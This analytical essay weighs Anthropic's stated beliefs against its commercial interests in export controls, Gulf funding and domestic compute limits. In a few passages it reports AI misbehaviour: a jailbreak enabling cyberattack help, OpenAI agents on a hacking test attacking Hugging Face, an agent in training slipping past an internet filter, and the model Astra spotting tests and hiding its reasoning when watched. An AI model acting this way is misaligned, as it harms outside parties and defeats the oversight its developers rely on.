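Chip controls hold back Chinese developers, many of whom publish models that anyone can run without paying Anthropic. The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers.

Anthropic also risks less than most AI companies do by quarreling with Nvidia. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies it with Trainium, a chip Amazon designed. Google, another early investor, agreed in October 2025 to provide up to a million of its own AI chips. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two main backers, and both compete with Nvidia in chip design, so they lose little if Nvidia loses the Chinese market.

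Thubron quotes Huang as saying, apparently about Amodei, that chief executives who ask for regulation are "advocating for themselves". Huang had earlier accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, points out that Anthropic was approaching a possible stock market listing, and that warnings about dangerous AI make its safety record more valuable to investors. The compulsory testing that Amodei proposed would cost Anthropic little, because it already tests its models, but could be a heavy burden for start-ups and universities. Yao and Guo also think that Amodei adopted Washington's view of China partly to repair the company's relations with the Trump administration.

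Fudan is in Shanghai and the export controls target China, so Fudan's researchers are no more neutral than the American officials who wrote the controls. Their argument about the cost of testing is sound, but it applies to domestic regulation and does not explain why Anthropic would want fewer chips in China.

Amodei says that Chinese developers are not really his competitors. Rude Vulture, a minor website, quotes him as saying that he has "almost never" lost a contract to a Chinese model and mostly competes with Google and OpenAI for corporate customers. If that is right, Anthropic gains less from export controls than its critics suppose. But Chinese models might be losing because the controls work, which would give Anthropic a good commercial reason to support them.

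Four of Anthropic's decisions offer some way to choose between these accounts.

| Decision | Cost, and who bore it | If belief drives Anthropic | If interest does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking Gulf investment, July 2025 | Anthropic's reputation; perhaps people living under the governments that profit | Reluctance, unless it needs the money to keep up | Acceptance |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 | Lost revenue for Anthropic; lost service for the customers | Refusal | Continued sales, unless refusal brings other benefits |
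| Responding to controls on its own models, June 2026 | Lost sales for Anthropic; lost access for all users | Support for government power to block models, even at a loss | Objection on whatever grounds are available |
| Leaving ITI, September 2026 | Anthropic's influence and its relations with suppliers and investors | Public support for the bills, perhaps departure | Support for the bills, but no need to leave |

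### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025, WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that dictators would probably profit and that he was unhappy about it. But he thought that more than $100 billion was available in the region and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. That September, the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

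Anthropic now wanted money from the UAE and Qatar, which gave critics an obvious complaint. Amodei had been arguing that democracies must keep ahead of autocracies, and in April the company had asked for a lower limit on small chip orders from countries in the same tier as those two.

Amodei defended seeking Gulf investment on the grounds that Anthropic wanted purely financial investment and still opposed putting large training clusters in the Gulf, where a government could seize them. He kept to roughly this view in January 2026, when he listed non-democratic countries with large data centres as a danger, though a smaller one than China. He also conceded that data centres in these countries might help democracies compete, and recommended caution where they are very large and the rule of law is weak.

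The distinction makes sense, because a minority stake does not give Qatar control of a model. It may still give Qatar some influence, because Anthropic, like other frontier developers, often needs new capital and so has a reason not to offend a fund it may want to approach again.

Belief can explain the decision only if it includes the view that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Amodei probably holds that view, but it would justify taking money from almost anyone, so it rules out very little. Financial interest predicts the decision without that assumption.

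The message is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for his employees. If he had cared only about money, he would have had less reason to tell them about his misgivings, although he must have known that a message to a large staff could leak. The message suggests that his misgivings were real and that Anthropic's need for capital outweighed them.

### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where Anthropic offers no service. The ban applied wherever the customer operated, whereas previously a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual sales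 rate was more than $5 billion, so the loss was probably a few percent of sales.

No law required this. BIS extended its Entity List controls later that month, but only to affiliates of companies already on the list.

In Washington in September, Amodei said that Anthropic was "very consistent" in advocating the same thing for chips, and denied that this was an attempt to "manipulate and order the chip market" (Washington Technology, *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*, 2025). The refusal makes that denial more believable, because Anthropic has given up some Chinese customers of its own and is not only asking Nvidia to do so.

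The decision may also have been good business. Chinese subsidiaries could have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for distillation, and Anthropic has since accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. American AI companies were short of computing power, so Anthropic could use the capacity it saved to serve other customers. Members of Congress who worry about China were also likely to approve. Anthropic itself estimated the loss.

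A company with Amodei's stated beliefs might have had a 60% chance of refusing these customers, and one that wanted only profit might have had a 40% chance, because refusing also had side benefits. If so, the refusal raises the probability that Anthropic is the first kind of company from 50% to 60%. These figures are guesses, but the refusal would be stronger evidence only if Anthropic had gained much less from it than it seems to have.

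### Criticising an investor

The argument that Anthropic can safely offend Nvidia weakened in November 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-based computing power from Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic did not become quieter about Nvidia's exports after Nvidia became an investor, which suggests that its suppliers and investors did not determine its policy. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy, told a Senate committee that powerful AI would be built during the current administration and that the leading country would shape the global order. Chhabra (2025) added that it "matters enormously" whether democracies or authoritarian states set the standard. A month later in Davos, Amodei compared Nvidia's exports to nuclear proliferation.

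This took some courage, because Nvidia had agreed to invest "up to" $10 billion and so could invest less. But Nvidia would have hurt itself by retaliating. Its stake is worth more if Anthropic does well, and it could hardly withhold chips from Anthropic's share of Microsoft's cloud without upsetting Microsoft, one of its biggest customers.

Self-interest could still explain Anthropic's position, because holding back Chinese competitors could be worth more to the company than Huang's goodwill, particularly if Huang's money was coming anyway. The investment also weakens a common assumption about Nvidia, since its leaders were willing to finance a company that was lobbying to close one of their markets. Both sides seem to have thought they could do business despite the quarrel.

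### When Washington controlled Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic itself became the target of an export control. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, from two recently released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

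Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that an Amazon researcher found it and that Andy Jassy passed the information on. If so, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the episode. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS would not confirm Jassy's role when he testified in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

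On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said the jailbreak was narrow, the flaws found with its help were minor, and other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything under the standard the order applied. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

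Yao and Guo at Fudan University see this as showing the limits of Anthropic's principles. In their view, the company had asked for stronger state power over AI, but when officials used that power against it, it played down the danger to protect its reputation before a share sale.

Amodei's earlier position on chip controls gives a more specific reason to suspect a double standard. Commerce acted by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia learned privately in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20. Amodei had called for a ban on that chip three months earlier, in an essay where he did not mention any need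 for a statute or a transparent process.

However, Amodei had already proposed almost the same standard in his June essay, which Yao and Guo date to 11 June, the day before the order, so Anthropic did not invent it to escape the order. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Officials would have to consider an independent assessment, and the law would have to protect developers from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

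The order was also much broader than any chip control. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere. It also reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply chain risk in February. Amodei wants to deny technology to adversaries and share it with allies, but the order applied equally to both.

Anthropic's objection was consistent with its position on chips about the target, but less so about procedure. Anthropic could reply that a mistaken chip order affects one supplier's sales to one country, while this order disconnected users around the world. That would be a reason to take more care with models, but not to accept private letters about chips.

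Outsiders cannot settle whether the order was justified because the government has not published its evidence. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department has its own centre for assessing models and that other departments did not need to review a letter of this kind. Reddie thinks that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, which supports Anthropic's complaint about the standard. But William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export-control programme, is more critical of the industry. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he calls it a "conceit" of technology companies that they can always fix such problems.

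The episode provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had to obey, so it did not choose its losses, and almost any company would have complained. OpenAI complained when it had to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model later in June, and Axios reports that both companies were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed process.

It did give Anthropic direct experience of the reaction Huang warns about in his main argument. Within days, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against overreliance on certain models, according to Axios. Reinsch has seen the same reaction to strict American controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment, with buyers looking elsewhere and other countries developing alternatives. Amodei can accept this and still oppose chip sales to China, but he has more to fear from that reaction in Canada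 or Europe, where his coalition would need members.

Anthropic had just lost sales to an export control, which gave it a new reason to want BIS to have less power. It still supported stricter chip controls, and by September it was prepared to clash with most of its industry over them.

### Leaving ITI over three bills

The three bills over which Anthropic left ITI, its trade association, restrict China's access to chips in different ways.

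- The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it licensed sales of sensitive chips to adversary countries, and wait while Congress reviewed them. Axios puts the review period at 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, so that officials could tell when smugglers had moved them.
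- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they did not adopt similar restrictions, their suppliers could face wider American controls.

All three have sponsors from both parties, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the administration gave technical advice on them without endorsing them. By 4 December, according to Eastland, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put them in the final defence bill with few changes, and Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The MATCH Act could be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

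A former congressman argues against the bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He expects the same with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He also cites the chip industry's warning that the tracking technology is untested and may not be feasible.

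The history is a good reason for caution. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence, because Beijing was keeping out most of Nvidia's licensed chips at the time. The MATCH Act also addresses part of the problem the satellite rules created, since it would try to stop other countries' suppliers from filling the gap. Its success depends on whether allies cooperate, and threatening their companies may not help.

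Supporters mainly want controls that an administration cannot drop within months, the way this one dropped its controls on the H20. Anthropic's support therefore fits its complaint in June that officials were making important decisions about AI case by case.

Anthropic could have supported the bills without leaving ITI, since OpenAI, another member, reportedly backed tighter controls in private. By leaving, Anthropic gave up its share in ITI's influence on every other subject and put itself publicly at odds with Google and Nvidia, both ITI members and Anthropic investors. The bills' provisions on overseas data centres could also hurt Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Chinese customers, although Anthropic might benefit if that capacity became available.

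The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because it left ITI before the press reported Huang's affair in late October and before the Democrats won Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, credit the scandal with fuelling the push for stricter controls. Hacker and Pierson's work on employers suggests discounting support for a law that is coming anyway. That discount should be smaller for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but not zero, because the bills had already passed a House committee and entered the Senate's package.

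Anthropic probably lost little by publicly breaking with the industry, though. It has its own lobbyists, and such a break helps a company that sells itself as the responsible one. Axios notes that Anthropic was also the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its caution on that subject again matches its commercial interest.

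### Small sacrifices and large sums

The refusal of Chinese-owned customers is the best evidence that Anthropic acts on belief, because it cost the most money and no rule required it. Leaving ITI adds a little evidence, as does Amodei's criticism of Nvidia after Nvidia agreed to invest, which is hard to explain if Anthropic takes its opinions from its suppliers. The Gulf investment is the best evidence that Anthropic acts out of financial interest. The record makes it somewhat more likely that Amodei means what he says about China, but much less likely that his beliefs alone determine what Anthropic does.

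The sums involved suggest how the two motives fit together. Anthropic gave up a few percent of its revenue for a principle. When it thought keeping to a principle could mean losing access to tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps its place at the frontier, it made an exception, which its chief executive told staff he regretted. This is how a sincere believer would behave if he thought his company had to survive to do any good, but also how a company would behave if it valued a reputation for principle and was willing to make moderate sacrifices for it, which is close to what Yao and Guo describe.

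These two possibilities are hard to separate because most of the sacrifices were public, and a public sacrifice improves a company's reputation whatever its motive. Sacrifices that Anthropic made without telling anyone would be better evidence, as would its support for a rule that limited its own computing power instead of China's. Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down is closer to such support than anything he has said about chip exports.

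## Limits on computing power at home, 2023–2026

Export controls on chips mainly hold back foreign developers. A limit on training runs inside the United States would hold back OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so a leader who supported one would be agreeing to restrict his own company. Leaders who act on their beliefs should accept such limits if they expect superintelligence soon and think it dangerous, while leaders who act on their companies' interests should resist them unless their competitors would lose more.

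A leader's AI forecast alone is a poor guide to their position on domestic compute limits. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years has a reason to slow down if they fear losing control of it, but a reason to hurry if they mainly fear China.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or rule applies to a model. It is convenient because a developer can calculate the amount before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure the Diffusion Rule later used for model weights. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the same threshold but also required that the training cost more than $100 million.

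For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 38% of the SB 1047 line. Meta would have crossed the line by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

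An H100 can perform almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers, and a large training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost around $140 million and meet both of the bill's conditions.

A fixed threshold gets less accurate over time. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 would need only about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, and the rule would no longer cover it. Distillation can also put much of a large model's ability into a smaller one. Legislators can lower the threshold, but the rule then covers more small developers with harmless models.

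These thresholds determined which developers had to report, run tests or write safety plans, but none of them capped anyone's computing power. Meeting those requirements costs a company far less than a ban on large training runs would.

### Altman's change of mind on licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, but he would prefer a threshold based on what models can do. Six days later he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for superintelligence projects. They suggested that developers might also agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year.

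Almost exactly two years later, at the Senate hearing where Altman argued for exporting the American stack, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He may have meant only a heavy-handed system, but a licence is a form of prior approval, so he had at least become less supportive of licensing.

Longer AGI timelines do not explain Altman's change of mind, since in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. His view of the danger seems to have changed more. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and soon afterwards he asked governments to regulate it. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think people would go extinct, and *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. He wrote the 2015 posts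 before he co-founded OpenAI, so his original concern did not come from its profits.

OpenAI's interests also changed. In May 2023 it had the most capable model, and a licensing system would have been hardest on companies trying to catch up. By May 2025 several competitors were close behind, OpenAI was releasing models frequently, and waiting for approval each time would have slowed it down. There were earlier signs that OpenAI was reluctant to be regulated. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties.

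Altman also had a political reason. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the senators in charge of the 2025 hearing disliked regulation. But a wish to please the administration does not fully explain Altman's position, because in 2026 he returned to the idea of limits while Trump was rejecting them. Interest and politics together explain his 2025 answer better than his forecast does. He may also have sincerely believed that the danger had receded, though that belief would have been convenient.

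### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Under SB 1047, developers of models above the threshold would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

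OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that AI safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. This was consistent with Altman's proposal for a federal licensing agency, though Congress was not about to create one. Meta objected that the bill would hold developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them.

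Anthropic first asked for amendments that would narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and drop a planned new regulator. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk gave clearer support, saying that California should probably pass it. His support fits the belief explanation, because he expected AI smarter than any human within two years and the bill would have covered his own company, xAI. The bill would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

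Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. OpenAI had asked him to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and both companies expressed support for it while calling for a national standard.

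Political donations are more revealing than endorsements. In 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million, campaigned against state AI laws and tried to defeat the RAISE Act's sponsor. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Brockman's donations were his own and do not prove what OpenAI wanted, but he had helped propose an international authority in 2023.

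### The call to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the argument had shifted from what developers should disclose toward how fast they should go. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate one. Willison (2026) names Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

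Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he was also talking to the White House about building such tools, and wanted the government rather than any company to decide when to use them. In those meetings, however, he mainly discussed how capable OpenAI's next model, Astra, would be.

In September, Amodei took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a hacking test, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much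 of the internet.

He proposed three steps:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law forbids such agreements.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

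Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, the same month he incorporated the company that became xAI. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. This is a reasonable explanation for Amodei's change of position, but he also has more to lose from a slowdown now that Anthropic is a leader, although he may have less to lose if all the companies slow down together and keep their places.

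Altman said he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. A few days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards and shared incident reporting. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. That goal is hard to reconcile with slowing recursive self-improvement unless OpenAI plans to use the researcher mostly for safety.

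On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as calling this "not a natural position for me". He added that developers should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, a requirement close to the licensing system he proposed in 2023.

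Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang did not join them. In July Zuckerberg had argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments. Two months later he drafted the voluntary accord on AI safety that six chief executives signed at the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang helped win support for the accord and wanted no new AI laws. At the lunch before the signing, Huang and others reportedly questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

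We can infer little about Huang's motives from his opposition to a slowdown, because he thinks AI is manageable and he also sells the chips that a slowdown might leave unsold. Zuckerberg is a better test of motive. He had said that superintelligence was in sight but did not want binding limits on it, though he may not think it dangerous. Meta was also behind the leading AI companies, and a slowdown would have helped it catch up only if its own models were exempt.

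### What Amodei says about chips and China

Amodei thinks American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allows. Bauschard (2026) quotes him in *The Race to What?* as warning that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against unauthorised distillation and model theft, while American developers slow down. As in his January essay, he wants the controls in order to gain time for safety.

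Bauschard objects that Amodei never defines the lead he wants to protect. A better AI model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers, and China might see a growing American lead as a reason to act before that lead becomes permanent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related objection using a mathematical model of a two-country race. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear.

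Fewer chips could still slow the sprint, which is all Amodei needs for a pause of a year or two. But he also wants Beijing's cooperation, and the controls may make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow China down as well. If American developers normally use four times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each operation four times as productive, their effective computing power grows sixteenfold a year. A government that halved their computing power once would then set them back by three months. If methods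 did not improve, the same cut would set them back by six months, nearly the whole lead. The actual setback would probably fall between three and six months, since researchers also need computing power to find better methods.

However, Amodei does not want the government to cut anyone's computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposed in November would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no figures for the thresholds, which a qualified government agency would set.

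Capability thresholds have a good technical basis, because computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. They also suit Anthropic, which could keep buying chips and using them to serve customers. Their main weakness is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where a model is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

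In 2026, Americans talked about local restrictions on data centres more than any other domestic limit on compute, and Amodei has little sympathy for these restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him calling public opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for economic worries about AI. In 2025, Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts of new power so that the industry could build more data centres.

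### Training pauses and their causes

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work in 2026, which is better evidence than an essay.

| Date | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's skill at hacking |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins during security tests, and wider concern about such incidents |
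| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access |
| November | Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Fortune (2026) also links the August pauses to growing alarm among the companies' own researchers, including those who signed the July letter. But any company whose software had just attacked outsiders would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether the companies acted from belief or interest. They show that a frontier developer can stop for some weeks without falling behind its competitors, which makes the companies' warnings about the harm caution would do them less convincing.

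*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, credits OpenAI for an expensive pause but reports that the company then released Astra even though outside testers said they could not determine whether it was safe. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

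That clause is consistent with Altman's argument about shared standards, which is that careful companies should not have to fall behind careless ones. It also means OpenAI's caution lasts only as long as its competitors are cautious too.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of belief because no accident forced it. Six weeks is a long time when competitors release new models every few months. But Anthropic could use the computing power to serve paying customers in the meantime, and the delay made Amodei's proposals for legislation more credible. Investors do not seem to have minded either, since Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% on the news.

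Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. Fourteen days is too short if safety requires a long wait, but the gap makes sense if Anthropic would lose its lead by waiting alone and Amodei thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. He gave much the same reason for seeking investment from the Gulf, and it has the same weakness here.

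In practice, evaluators have also received less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but says that neither gives evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

### Do the warnings protect the leading companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was largely responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Huang had made a similar complaint about Amodei. The accusation is that frightening people about AI leads to rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

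The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps new competitors out. In September 2026, Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites Stigler to answer that they seek regulation that would not bankrupt them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more moderate version of the argument. He agrees that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

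The timing of the leaders' requests gives this argument some support. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, and opposed prior approval in 2025, when others had caught up. In 2024, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, Amodei wanted to weaken the state's power to act before harm occurred. In 2026, when Anthropic was ahead, he asked for the state to have the power to block models. Altman's return to limits in 2026 does not fit the pattern, because OpenAI was no longer clearly ahead by then. Models also became much more dangerous between 2024 and 2026, so someone with no stake in either company could have changed their mind as Amodei did.

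Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. His 2026 proposals would also apply only to frontier developers. A capability threshold binds the leading company first, while companies behind it can continue until they reach the same point. That would shrink Anthropic's lead, which is hard to reconcile with a motive of keeping competitors out. A company just below the frontier might still worry that a regulator used to dealing with Anthropic would apply Anthropic's methods to everyone.

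The details of the proposal are better evidence than these general arguments. An industry that wanted friendly regulation would normally ask for a single federal law that overrode the states and protected companies from lawsuits. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei asks for neither. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he wants careless companies to be liable even if they comply with the rules. Judging from the discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Sacks preferred product liability as the remedy. Amodei would keep it but thinks it is not enough by itself.

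Another reply is that if warnings about extinction were good for business, more heads of the largest technology companies would presumably have given them. Most have played down the danger. In 2023 Satya Nadella told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and two years later Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said such fears were overhyped. By the end of 2024 Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

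This is a strong reply to the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but a weaker one to Sacks, who was accusing only Anthropic. Nvidia sells to every developer and Meta gave its best models away, so neither would gain from rules that kept small developers out, while Anthropic might. The heads of the largest companies also had commercial reasons to sound relaxed, so their calm is no better evidence about AI than Amodei's alarm.

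Warnings can also help a company even if they don't lead to regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of its responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell this to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practices. He describes this as a way to make the whole industry safer, and it may be. But Anthropic's reputation for caution also helps it hire researchers, which gives it a commercial reason to issue warnings.
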